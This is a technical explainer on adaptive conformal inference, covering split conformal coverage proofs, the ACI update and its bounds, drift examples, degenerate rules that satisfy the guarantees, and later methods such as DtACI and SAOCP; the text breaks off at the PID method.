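# Adaptive conformal inference under drift: restored coverage and hidden model degradation

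## Prediction sets, coverage and what drift does to them

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) is a statistical method for making predictions when the distribution of the data changes over time in unknown ways. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It works with almost any existing model that forecasts a sequence of outcomes, such as daily electricity demand, the volatility of a share or the length of hospital stays. Instead of a single answer, ACI gives a prediction set, which is an interval when the outcome is a number and a list of candidates when it is a category. After each outcome, it adjusts the size of the next set so that, over the long run, the sets contain the truth at a rate the user has chosen, such as 90%. Because this adjustment is automatic, a hospital or trading desk that monitors only this rate can see a steady 90%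 while the underlying model gets worse.

ACI modifies an older procedure, split conformal prediction, which assumes that conditions do not change.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The procedure starts from a fitted model $\hat f$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $\hat f(x)$. The model may be a linear regression or a neural network, and it need not be accurate. The analyst then takes $n$ cases with known outcomes that were not used in the fitting, and computes a nonconformity score for each, which is large when the outcome fits the prediction badly. For numerical outcomes the usual score is the absolute error, $s(x,y) = |y - \hat f(x)|$. For a classifier, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. The resulting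 $n$ scores are called the calibration scores.

Next the analyst picks a target miscoverage rate $\alpha$ (10%, for 90% coverage), sorts the calibration scores from smallest to largest and reads off the $k$-th, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score $\hat q$. For a new input, the prediction set consists of every candidate answer whose score would be no larger than $\hat q$:

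$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat q \,\}.$$

With the absolute error as score, this is simply the interval $\hat f(x) \pm \hat q$.

Suppose a temperature model has 99 calibration scores and the target is 90% coverage. Then $k = 90$. If the 90th smallest error is 4.2 degrees and the model forecasts 15 degrees for tomorrow, the interval runs from 10.8 to 19.2 degrees. The formula uses $n+1$ rather than $n$ to account for the new case. This small correction matters only when there are few scores. With eight scores, $k = 9$, but there is no ninth score, so the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

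What the user gets for this is the marginal coverage guarantee,

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

It holds for any model, any score, any distribution of the data and any $n$, on one condition, which is exchangeability.

### Why the guarantee holds

A sequence of cases is exchangeable if shuffling it does not change its joint distribution, so the order carries no information. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

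The proof takes a few lines. If the $n$ calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, and the model was fixed beforehand, then the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. Leave ties aside. The new score is then as likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$ as the second smallest, or the largest: its rank is uniform on $1, 2, \dots, n+1$. The new outcome falls inside the prediction set exactly when its score is no larger than the $k$-th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when its rank is at most $k$. The probability of that is

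$$\frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1},$$

which is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by at most $1/(n+1)$. With 99 calibration scores it is 90% on the nose.

The argument depends only on the new case being like the old ones, not on the quality of the model. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the intuition that the calibration scores measure how well the model predicts, and exchangeability carries that measurement over to future cases.

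The coverage guarantee is marginal, meaning that the probability is an average over all the cases that might turn up. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which group A makes up 90% of a population and group B the other 10%, and the sets always contain the truth for A and never for B. Marginal coverage is then 90%. Coverage of 90% for each input separately would be better, but without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee that with sets of useful size.

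The coverage guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples. An unusual sample produces sets whose true coverage is somewhat off target for as long as its scores remain in use. With 1,000 calibration scores and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92%, so a small shortfall is not evidence that anything has changed.

### Coverage, set size and accuracy

Coverage is how often the prediction sets contain the true answer, so 90% coverage does not mean that the model is 90% accurate. Accuracy describes the model's single best answer, such as how large its errors usually are or how often a classifier's top choice is right. Set size, the width of the interval or the length of the list, links the two because the procedure reaches its coverage by making the sets as large as the model's errors require. A model that fits the data badly still gets 90% coverage,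 but with wide intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that these intervals are no wider than is needed to make up for the model's errors.

A method can reach its target coverage with no predictive skill. If the scores are random noise, the sets become random samples of the possible answers, just big enough to hit the target rate. An infinitely large set is always valid, as Sun notes in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), so researchers also judge a method by its efficiency, meaning how small its sets are at a given coverage. *AdaptiveConformal* (Susmann, Chambaz and Josse, 2024), a paper that accompanies a software package for these methods, gives the example of a forecaster who wants 50% coverage and alternates between zero-width and infinite intervals. The hit rate converges on 50% even though none of the intervals is useful.

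So a model can hold one of the three quantities and lose another:

- If its errors grow and someone recalibrates the sets, coverage survives while accuracy falls and the sets get larger.
- If its errors grow and nobody touches the intervals, set size survives while coverage falls.
- A classifier can go on naming the right class first in 80% of cases while, in the other 20%, the true class slips from second place to tenth. Accuracy stays at 80%. Short lists that used to catch the runner-up now miss, and coverage drops.

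*Marginally Useful* (Cotton, 2026) considers two forecasters who make the same point predictions but state different probability distributions around them. Intervals built from absolute errors use only the point predictions, so both forecasters get the same intervals and the same coverage at every level. Yet they can differ by any amount in log-score, a standard measure of forecast quality equal to the logarithm of the probability density a forecast gave to the actual outcome.

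Cotton also calculates the loss from using the pooled past errors as the forecast distribution for every new case. Let $R$ be the model's error and $X$ the input. Compared with a forecaster who knows the true error distribution for each input, the expected loss in log-score is $I(R;X)$, the mutual information between error and input, which measures how much information the input still carries about the error once the prediction is made. No recalibration that ignores the input can reduce this loss. The identity is easy to check, but it applies more narrowly than the paper's tone suggests. It covers only scores of the plain absolute-error type, and Cotton says that scores scaled to the difficulty of each input escape it. For the scores it covers, resizing the prediction sets does not make the forecast better informed.

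### Kinds of drift

Drift means that new cases stop resembling the calibration cases, so the rank of a new score is no longer uniform and the coverage proof fails at its first step. Drift takes several forms, depending on what changes in the data.

Covariate shift, or drift in the inputs, changes the mix of cases but not the relation between input and outcome. If a hospital opens a geriatric ward, it sees older patients, but a 75-year-old with given test results has the same risk as before. Label shift, or drift in the outcomes, changes how common each outcome is, but cases that share an outcome look the same as before. During a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, with the usual symptoms. In what many authors call concept drift, the relation itself changes, so the same input leads to a different outcome. For example, a new drug might halve the death rate among patients whose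 charts are indistinguishable from last year's.

Input drift alone can break coverage. Take groups A and B again and let B's share rise from 10% to 30%. Coverage falls from 90% to 70%, though the model predicts as well as before for each group. For input drift and for pure outcome drift, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration score by how much more common its kind of case has become. The analyst has to know or estimate those weights, which is feasible when they depend on the input alone or on the outcome alone. When the relation between input and outcome has changed, the weights depend on both jointly, and estimating them requires knowing how the outcome now depends on the input, which is uncertain.

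Some drift does not reduce coverage. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of distances. Each is the distance between the distribution of the list of errors and its distribution after the new case is swapped with an old one. The data affect this bound only through the errors, so coverage stays the same if the inputs shift a lot but the distribution of the errors does not change. Drift can also raise coverage. In an illustrative simulation by Susmann and colleagues, the standard deviation of the noise drops from 0.2 to 0.1 halfway through 500 observations. An interval sized for the first half at their 80% target would cover about 99% of the observations in the second half.

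The speed of drift matters as well as its kind. Abrupt drift happens at a specific time, such as when new legislation changes how a market behaves, an example Sun mentions. Only scores from after the change describe current conditions, so there is a clear cutoff to find. Gradual drift, such as seasonal change in disease data, has no such cutoff. Every old score is slightly out of date, the oldest most of all, and coverage falls gradually with no sudden drop.

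Regular refitting does not necessarily fix the problem either. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices with a standard model, refitting it and recomputing the quantile on the latest 1,250 trading days (about five years). With the nominal miscoverage level held at 10%, coverage over two-year stretches was still sometimes far from 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, the intervals failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company. Gibbs and Candès show four of twelve shares, chosen because the fixed-level method visibly failed on them, so their results establish that such failures happen but not how often.

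### An example with known numbers

Real data rarely show how much a model has decayed, so this example is artificial. Suppose a forecasting model's errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the target coverage is 90%, and the calibration sample is large enough that sampling error is negligible. The 90% quantile of the absolute error is then 1.645, so every interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.645.

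If the standard deviation of the errors rises to $\sigma$ and the intervals stay the same, coverage becomes the probability that a standard normal variable lies within $1.645/\sigma$ of zero. That probability is 0.794 for $\sigma = 1.3$ and 0.589 for $\sigma = 2$.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Coverage of the unchanged interval | Expected misses in 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 10 |
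| 1.1 | 86.5% | 13 to 14 |
| 1.2 | 83.0% | 17 |
| 1.3 | 79.4% | 20 to 21 |
| 2.0 | 58.9% | 41 |

An increase of 30% in the typical error doubles the rate of misses. Smaller changes are hard to detect from the miss count. Without drift, the number of misses in 100 independent forecasts has a standard deviation of 3, so 21 misses would be surprising but 13 or 14 would not. The miss count also doesn't identify the cause. Harder inputs, a different mix of outcomes or a broken relation between inputs and outcomes could each have raised the standard deviation of the errors to 1.3, and coverage would be 79% in every case.

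An operator can respond to such a loss of coverage by widening the intervals until nine in ten outcomes fall inside them again. ACI does this without an estimate of the new standard deviation, by lowering the nominal miscoverage level a little after each miss. The operator can also tell the people who use the model, or are responsible for it, that its errors are now 30% larger than when they approved it, so that they can look for the cause, retrain it or stop using it.

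An operator can report the model's decline, repair the coverage of its intervals, or do both. If the operator only reports the decline, users are warned but still get intervals that miss twice as often as stated. Repairing coverage alone gives users intervals that are right nine times in ten, but doesn't tell them that the model has become worse.

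## How adaptive conformal inference restores long-run coverage

ACI repairs coverage by changing a single number and leaves the model and the nonconformity score alone. Split conformal prediction reads the quantile of the calibration scores at the target level $\alpha$ every time. ACI reads it at an adapted level $\alpha_t$, which usually starts at $\alpha$ and moves after each outcome. Write $\text{err}_t = 1$ if the outcome at time $t$ fell outside the prediction set (a miss) and $\text{err}_t = 0$ if it fell inside (a hit). Then

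$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, a small positive number that the user picks in advance. After a miss the level falls, so the next quantile is higher and the next set is larger. After a hit the level rises a little and the set shrinks.

In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès use $\gamma = 0.005$ with a target miss rate of 10%. A hit then adds 0.0005 to the level and a miss subtracts 0.0045. The table applies these settings to the forecasting model of the previous section, whose errors are normal with standard deviation 1.

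| Time | Adapted level | Interval: forecast plus or minus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 1.645 | hit |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 1.642 | hit |
| 3 | 0.1010 | 1.640 | miss |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 1.662 | miss |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 1.685 | hit |
| 6 | 0.0925 | 1.682 | |

Two misses in a row widen the interval by less than 3%. Nine hits exactly offset one miss, so the level stays steady only while one outcome in ten falls outside its interval. If misses are more frequent, the level falls and the intervals widen until the miss rate returns to 10%.

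### The ideal level and the pinball loss

The update follows a level that nobody can observe directly. Let $M_t(\beta)$ be the probability that the outcome at time $t$ misses a set built at nominal level $\beta$. Without drift, $M_t(\beta)$ is close to $\beta$. With drift it is not, but some other nominal level may still produce a real miss rate of $\alpha$. Gibbs and Candès define the ideal level as the largest one that does not exceed the target:

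$$\alpha_t^* = \sup\{\beta \in [0,1] : M_t(\beta) \le \alpha\}.$$

If the quantile function is continuous and ties have probability zero, then $M_t(\alpha_t^*) = \alpha$, so a set built at level $\alpha_t^*$ has coverage exactly $1 - \alpha$ at time $t$.

Suppose the standard deviation of the errors rises from 1 to 1.3 while all the calibration scores date from before the change. The interval needs a half-width of $1.3 \times 1.645 = 2.14$ to cover 90% again. Only 3.25% of the old scores are larger than 2.14, so the ideal level is 0.0325. If the standard deviation doubles instead, the ideal level is 0.001. ACI lowers the level gradually. After the rise to 1.3, with $\gamma = 0.005$, its average path takes about 160 outcomes to go from 0.10 to 0.05, which cuts the miss rate from 21% to 13%.

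The update is also a case of gradient descent, the standard way to minimise a loss by small steps downhill. Let $\beta_t$ be the largest nominal level at which the set would still have contained the outcome. If 4% of the calibration scores are larger than the new score, $\beta_t$ is about 0.04, and any set built at a higher level misses. The pinball loss charges for the distance between $\beta_t$ and the level in use, at different rates on the two sides:

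$$\ell(\alpha_t, \beta_t) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(\beta_t - \alpha_t) & \text{if } \alpha_t < \beta_t \text{ (a hit)},\\ (1-\alpha)(\alpha_t - \beta_t) & \text{if } \alpha_t > \beta_t \text{ (a miss)}. \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss per unit of distance is nine times as large after a miss as after a hit. The slope of the loss in $\alpha_t$ is $-\alpha$ for a hit and $1-\alpha$ for a miss, which is $\text{err}_t - \alpha$ in both cases. A gradient descent step with step size $\gamma$ therefore changes $\alpha_t$ to $\alpha_t - \gamma(\text{err}_t - \alpha)$, which is the ACI update.

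Because the slope is constant on each side, the size of an error does not affect the step. An outcome just outside the interval and one ten interval widths away each lower the level by 0.0045. Gibbs and Candès mention the link to gradient descent only in passing. The usual theory of online gradient descent compares a method with the best fixed level in hindsight, but the ideal level moves under drift.

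### Why the long-run rate comes out right

The main theorem about ACI assumes nothing about the data. It needs one convention, that the method issues the set of all possible answers when the level is below 0 and the empty set when it is above 1.

The proof begins by showing that the level stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Each update moves the level by less than $\gamma$, so it could fall below $-\gamma$ only if it were already negative. But when the level is negative, the set contains every answer, so the outcome cannot miss and the level rises. Similarly, when the level is above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls.

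Next, add up the updates from time 1 to time $T$. The intermediate levels cancel (mathematicians say that the sum telescopes), which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha T = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

On the left is the number of misses in excess of the target. On the right are only the first level, the last level and the step size. Since the last level lies between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, dividing by $T$ gives

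$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

As $T$ grows, the right-hand side goes to zero and the average miss rate converges to the target.

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the bound is $0.905/(0.005\,T)$, or $181/T$. After 1,000 steps it allows a deviation of 18 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee. After 10,000 steps it allows 1.8 points, but 10,000 steps is about 40 years of daily stock market data.

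The proof also gives a tighter bound on misses alone. The figure of 181 is the largest possible excess of hits, which occurs if the level climbs to its maximum. Misses can exceed the target by at most $(\alpha_1 + \gamma)/\gamma = 21$, however long the stream. After 1,000 steps the miss rate can therefore be at most 12.1%, although it could still be zero. The bound on misses is tighter because a level that starts at 0.1 can fall only a short way before the prediction sets include every possible outcome.

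The identity also gives the cost of adjusting to a particular change. In the example with 30% larger errors, the level has to travel from 0.10 to 0.0325, and at 0.005 per excess miss that takes 13.5 excess misses. A larger step size makes the journey cheaper. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, turn the bound around and solve for the step size that guarantees a chosen accuracy $\delta$ after $N$ outcomes:

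$$\gamma = \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)}{\delta N - 1}.$$

For one percentage point after 1,000 outcomes, this gives $\gamma = 0.1$. A single miss would then take the level from 10% to 1%.

The argument does not use any property of conformal prediction. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström note that even random sets satisfy the bound, provided the method respects the two boundaries. They also ran ACI on a data set of 6,497 wines, predicting the quality score from chemical measurements, first with conformal intervals and then with ordinary least-squares regression intervals. On their own, the regression intervals have no coverage guarantee on such data, but the feedback produced nearly the same coverage in both runs, with miss rates of 9.94% and 9.91% respectively. The average finite widths were within a thousandth of a point of each other on the quality scale.

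The proof requires that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends the argument by dividing the stream into phases, each with its own level and telescoping sum. Each phase has its own allowance of excess misses, so the total allowance grows with the number of phases.

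### Coverage at a single time

Split conformal prediction guarantees a coverage probability for each new case. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) notes that ACI instead guarantees average coverage over all test points. Gibbs and Candès can describe coverage at a single moment only by making assumptions about how the data change.

The setting is a hidden Markov model. At each time the environment is in some unobserved state, such as a calm or a turbulent market, and the next state depends only on the current one. Given the states, the observations are independent. The score and the calibration quantiles stay fixed, as in split conformal prediction with no refitting. The level and the state together have settled into a unique stationary distribution, which in practice means the method has been running for some time. Each state $a$ has its own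 ideal level $\alpha_a^*$ strictly between 0 and 1. In every state, the real miss rate $M$ changes by at most $L$ times any change in the nominal level. If the calibration quantiles match the current state perfectly, $L = 1$.

Under these assumptions Theorem 4.2 of Gibbs and Candès bounds the average squared error in coverage at any single time. Write $D$ for the average distance that the ideal level moves in one step. Then

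$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M(\alpha_t \mid A_t) - \alpha)^2\big] \le \frac{L(1+\gamma)}{\gamma}\,D + \frac{L\gamma}{2},$$

where $A_t$ is the state at time $t$. The proof follows the squared distance between the adapted level and the ideal one. On average an update reduces it by at least $2\gamma/L$ times the squared coverage error. The randomness of hits and misses adds back at most $\gamma^2$, and the movement of the ideal level adds at most $2(1+\gamma)D$. In the stationary regime the additions and reductions balance, and rearranging the balance gives the theorem.

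A small step size makes the drift part of the bound large, because the level lags behind the ideal level as it moves. A large step size increases $L\gamma/2$, because the level fluctuates even when the ideal level is constant. The best compromise is $\gamma = \sqrt{2D}$, so faster drift calls for larger steps. By this formula, $\gamma = 0.005$ suits an ideal level that moves about 0.3 percentage points over a trading year of 250 days. Nobody knows $D$ beforehand, and Gibbs and Candès do not claim that the formula is usable in practice. They chose 0.005 because the level was fairly stable at that value and still responded to the shifts they saw. With much smaller steps, ACI behaved like the fixed-level method.

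The bound is loose. With no drift and $L = 1$, it allows a typical coverage error of 5 points at $\gamma = 0.005$. A direct calculation for that case gives about 1.5 points, because the average of $(\alpha - \text{err}_t)^2$ is roughly 0.09 and the proof replaces it by 1. At $\gamma = 0.05$, the same calculation gives 4.7 points. Even without drift, the true coverage of ACI's sets fluctuates around 90% indefinitely.

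Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of that wandering is unavoidable for any method with such a tight long-run guarantee. An oracle that knows the distribution of the data and covers each case with probability exactly 90% has a standard deviation of 30 misses over 10,000 independent cases. ACI with the settings above never runs more than 21 misses over target. To keep the count that close, it has to depart from the oracle repeatedly.

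Gui and colleagues consider all methods whose average miss rate stays within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every possible data sequence. They count how often such a method and the oracle disagree about whether a case is a hit or a miss when the data are independent and stable. The lowest worst-case number of disagreements any such method can achieve grows like $T^{\max(1/2,\,\beta)}$. Up to $\beta = 1/2$, the constraint does not raise the growth rate, because estimating a quantile from data already produces on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ disagreements. Above $1/2$, the constraint sets the rate. ACI with a fixed step size has $\beta = 1$, and at that tightness even the best method disagrees with the oracle on a constant fraction of cases. Their analysis uses a form of ACI that moves the score threshold directly instead of the nominal level, but the count of misses is bounded in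 both forms.

### Share prices and election night

Gibbs and Candès first tested ACI in the volatility experiment where the fixed-level method had failed. They forecast the square of a stock's daily return with a GARCH(1,1) model, a standard tool in finance that predicts tomorrow's variance from a constant, today's squared return and today's variance estimate. ACI used the same daily refits and 1,250-day window as the fixed-level method, and it started at a level of 0.1. The score was the absolute forecast error divided by the forecast. They measured local coverage as the fraction of hits in a moving window of 500 trading days, or about two years.

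For comparison, they plotted the same moving average for random sequences in which each day has an independent 10% chance of a miss. ACI's local coverage stayed within the range of these sequences for the four shares where the fixed level failed, including Fannie Mae in 2008. They report that ACI also did well on the other eight series.

This is a good result, but part of it follows from the telescoping identity alone. The excess miss rate over any 500 days equals the fall in the level over those days divided by $500 \times 0.005 = 2.5$. If the level starts at 0.1, coverage over the window cannot be lower than 85.8%, whatever the market does. Stable local coverage means that the level ended each window near where it started. Gibbs and Candès plot the level and the coverage but not the interval widths, so a reader cannot tell how much wider the intervals for Fannie Mae became.

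The local coverage of ACI swung much farther from 90% when the score was the plain absolute error instead of the error divided by the forecast. Raw errors grow with volatility, so their distribution changes whenever the market does, and the ideal level has to move a long way each time. A larger step size helped only partly. Dividing by the forecast removes much of this drift from the scores, which leaves less for ACI to correct.

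Their other experiment concerned the 2020 American presidential election. On election night, *The Washington Post* used conformal intervals to predict the final vote in counties that had not yet reported. Ordinary conformal prediction would be valid if counties reported in random order, but eastern counties report before western ones, and small rural counties before large urban ones.

Gibbs and Candès rebuilt the core of the newspaper's method for Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 counties. The model used ethnicity, age, sex, income and education to predict the relative change from the Democratic vote four years earlier. After the first 500 counties, they refitted the model before each new county on a random three quarters of the counties already reported and used the rest for calibration. The score measured how far an outcome lay outside a band between two predicted quantiles.

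Gibbs and Candès arranged the counties by time zone, from the east coast to Hawaii, and shuffled them within each zone. Coverage over 300 counties dropped sharply for the fixed-level method when the stream crossed into a new zone. ACI's coverage stayed near 90%, fluctuating as much as it would if misses were independent. The simulated order reproduced the delay from east to west but not the delay from rural to urban counties, which might have been harder to handle because it brings a different kind of county late in the night. Gibbs and Candès consider two domains too few to establish how widely the method works.

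### A rule that satisfies the guarantee and predicts nothing

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the same kind of cheating as alternating between zero-width and infinite intervals, but for any coverage target. For 90% coverage, the rule outputs the set of all possible answers in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth. Its coverage converges to the target at the rate $1/T$, the same rate as in ACI's bound, although it doesn't use the data.

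Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, consider a random version of the cheating rule, which outputs the empty set with probability $\alpha$ and the set of all numbers otherwise. Before the draw, the probability of coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$ at every step. Once the set is drawn, that probability is either 1 or 0. Their measure, training-conditional regret, is the sum over all steps of the distance between $1-\alpha$ and the probability that the set will cover, given the past and any random draws. Over $T$ steps, the cheating rule's regret is at least $\alpha T$ when $\alpha$ is at most one half. With a 10% miscoverage target ($\alpha = 0.1$), the expected distance is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ at every step. Liang and colleagues distinguish the gap of an average, which determines long-run coverage error, from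 the average of the gaps, which is the average regret. Low average regret implies good long-run coverage, but the converse is false.

Ordinary conformal guarantees have a similar weakness. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that on exchangeable data, a method can return an empty set, which gives the user no information, at random in, say, 5% of cases and still have a valid 90% marginal guarantee if it raises the coverage of the remaining sets to 94.7%.

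Probably nobody would deploy such a rule, but ACI can end up behaving like it. ACI starts from the quantiles of real scores, and when the drift is mild, its sets are informative and Theorem 4.2 limits the error at each time. But suppose the model breaks so badly that every new error is larger than every calibration score, and the calibration scores stay fixed. With the usual settings, the first 23 outcomes all miss and the level drops below zero. ACI then issues all-inclusive sets, and each hit raises the level by 0.0005 until it is positive again. The next set is finite and misses, which lowers the level by 0.0045, and nine all-inclusive sets follow. From then on, one outcome in ten misses, so long-run coverage is 90% even though the model has no predictive value left.

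Gui and colleagues even use these extreme sets on purpose. The method that attains their best possible rate is split conformal prediction with one addition. It outputs the set of all answers when another miss would push the count out of its permitted band, and the empty set when another hit would. On stable data with a loose band, it rarely needs to output either.

One way to exclude the cheating rule is to require more than correct coverage on average. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström would require nested sets, where the set at 99% confidence always contains the set at 90%. This is sensible but does not exclude the rule, because its sets are nested if a single random number per case decides between empty and everything at all confidence levels. Bastani and colleagues ask for correct coverage among the rounds that used the same threshold. The cheating rule fails this test because its all-inclusive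 sets cover 100% of the time and its empty sets never do. The method of Bastani and colleagues, one of several later variants, aims for this stronger property.

The distribution-free guarantee for ACI itself is a bound on the number of misses. With the settings used here, at most $0.1\,T + 21$ of the first $T$ outcomes fall outside their sets, whether the predictions come from a good model, a bad one or a random number generator. The guarantee does not give a coverage probability for the next case or for any particular group, and it does not limit the size of the sets.

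The coverage bound can expose a fault in the implementation. If a log contained 40 excess misses when the bound allowed fewer, either outcomes had gone missing, someone had altered the update, or the software had capped the width of its intervals. Capping removes the boundary rule that the proof depends on, though it is tempting because an infinite interval looks absurd on a screen.

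## Later online methods and where each one stores the correction

The best step size for ACI depends on the speed of the drift, which nobody knows in advance. Most later methods try to solve this problem. They still use feedback from hits and misses, but they adjust different things: the nominal level, the step size, the width of the interval, the stored errors or the choice of model. An operator who wants to detect drift has to know which of these a method adjusts.

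### Learning the step size

AgACI, which Zaffran and colleagues proposed in 2022, runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes and combines their intervals. Susmann and colleagues describe it as using one weighted average for the lower end and another for the upper end, with more weight at each end for copies whose past bounds there had a low pinball loss. The interval therefore need not be centred on the forecast. Because no single adapted level describes the interval, the usual proof doesn't apply, and the evidence for AgACI's long-run coverage is empirical. The weights show which step sizes have worked. If most of the weight is on the smallest or largest step size, the user should probably try a wider range.

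With DtACI (dynamically-tuned ACI), Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, average the levels instead of the interval ends. They run eight copies with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, each double the one before. Copy $i$ has its own level $\alpha_t^i$ and a weight $w_t^i$, which changes after every outcome:

$$\bar w_t^i = w_t^i\, e^{-\eta\,\ell(\alpha_t^i,\beta_t)}, \qquad w_{t+1}^i = (1-\sigma)\,\bar w_t^i + \frac{\sigma}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar w_t^j .$$

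Here $\ell$ is the pinball loss from the previous section and $k$ is the number of copies. The first formula reduces the weight of copies with a high loss. The second shares a small fraction $\sigma$ of the total weight equally among the copies, so a copy that has done badly for years can still recover quickly. For periods of 500 outcomes and a 10% target, the recommended settings are $\eta \approx 2.8$ and $\sigma = 0.001$. If an outcome is more extreme than every calibration score, a copy at level 0.10 has a loss of 0.09 and a copy at 0.03 has a loss of 0.027, which raises the second copy's weight by 19% relative to the first.

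DtACI has a guarantee about the distance between its level and the ideal level $\alpha_t^*$. Over any period $I$ of the chosen length $|I|$,

$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I} \frac{p}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_t-\alpha_t^*)^2\big] \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log |I|}{|I|}}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{V}{|I|}}\right),$$

where $V$ is the expected total distance that the ideal level moves during the period. The proof bounds the extra pinball loss compared with the ideal level, then shows that this extra loss is at least $p/2$ times the squared distance. Unlike the 2021 theorem on coverage at a single time, this one needs no hidden Markov model and allows refitting. It does require the density of $\beta_t$ to be at least $p > 0$ everywhere between 0 and 1. That condition fails if the model breaks so badly that every new error exceeds all the old ones, because $\beta_t$ is then always zero.

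DtACI's average miss rate provably converges to the target only if $\eta$ and $\sigma$ shrink to zero, but shrinking them makes the method slow to discount old data. Gibbs and Candès therefore advise keeping both constant, which gives up the guarantee of an exact long-run rate. They found a bias in some cases, but it was too small to matter in practice.

In one simulation comparing AgACI and DtACI, the mean of the data jumps between −0.075 and 0.075 for a third of the stream, between −1.5 and 1.5 for the next third, and then by small amounts again. AgACI, which weights old and new losses similarly, was slow to raise its average step size when the large jumps began and never lowered it when they ended. DtACI's average step size rose and fell with the size of the jumps. An operator can therefore use it to track how fast the ideal level is moving, but not how much worse the model has become.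 If a model gets worse once and stays worse, small steps soon have the lowest loss again and the average step size falls back.

### Shrinking steps and short-lived experts

On stable data, a fixed step size keeps the level fluctuating forever. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates proposed steps that shrink over time, so that the level can settle. The telescoping proof survives in a weaker form. If the steps $\gamma_t$ never increase, dividing each update by its own step and summing by parts gives

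$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{1+2\gamma_1}{T\,\gamma_T}.$$

With steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the bound falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/T$. The method also responds slowly to late drift. In the running example, where errors grow by 30%, the adjustment produces 67.5 excess misses if the step has shrunk to 0.001, five times as many as at 0.005.

In scale-free online gradient descent (SF-OGD), the past hits and misses determine how fast the step shrinks. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, apply it to the half-width $r_t$ of the interval:

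$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma\,\frac{\text{err}_t-\alpha}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\text{err}_i-\alpha)^2}} .$$

When one outcome in ten misses, the sum under the root grows by about 0.09 per outcome, so the effective step is about a third of $\gamma$ after 100 outcomes and a thirtieth after 10,000. The published bound on the coverage error is of order $\alpha^{-2}\,T^{-1/4}\log T$. For a 10% target and 10,000 outcomes, that expression is about 92, so it places no limit on an error that cannot exceed 1. Summation by parts again gives a much tighter bound, limiting the deviation to 3.4 percentage points after 10,000 outcomes with the recommended $\gamma = D/\sqrt{3}$, where $D$ is the largest possible error.

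Because SF-OGD's steps shrink over time, Bhatnagar and colleagues also built SAOCP (strongly adaptive online conformal prediction). It starts a new copy of SF-OGD, called an expert, at every time step and gives each one a limited lifetime. With the usual setting, an expert that starts at an odd-numbered time lasts 8 steps, and one that starts at time 1,024 lasts 8,192. New experts still take large steps, so they can quickly gain weight in the combined prediction after an abrupt change.

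Bhatnagar and colleagues judge methods by strongly adaptive regret, which is the largest extra pinball loss over any period of a given length, compared with the best fixed width for that period. SAOCP's bound grows roughly with the square root of the length and holds for all lengths at once, whereas DtACI's holds for one length chosen in advance. But the constants in SAOCP's bound are large. In a stream of 10,000 outcomes with a 90% coverage target, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for every period shorter than about 2,800 outcomes, so it gives no useful guarantee for those periods.

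### Moving the threshold and forecasting the errors

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, move the score threshold $q_t$ directly:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha).$$

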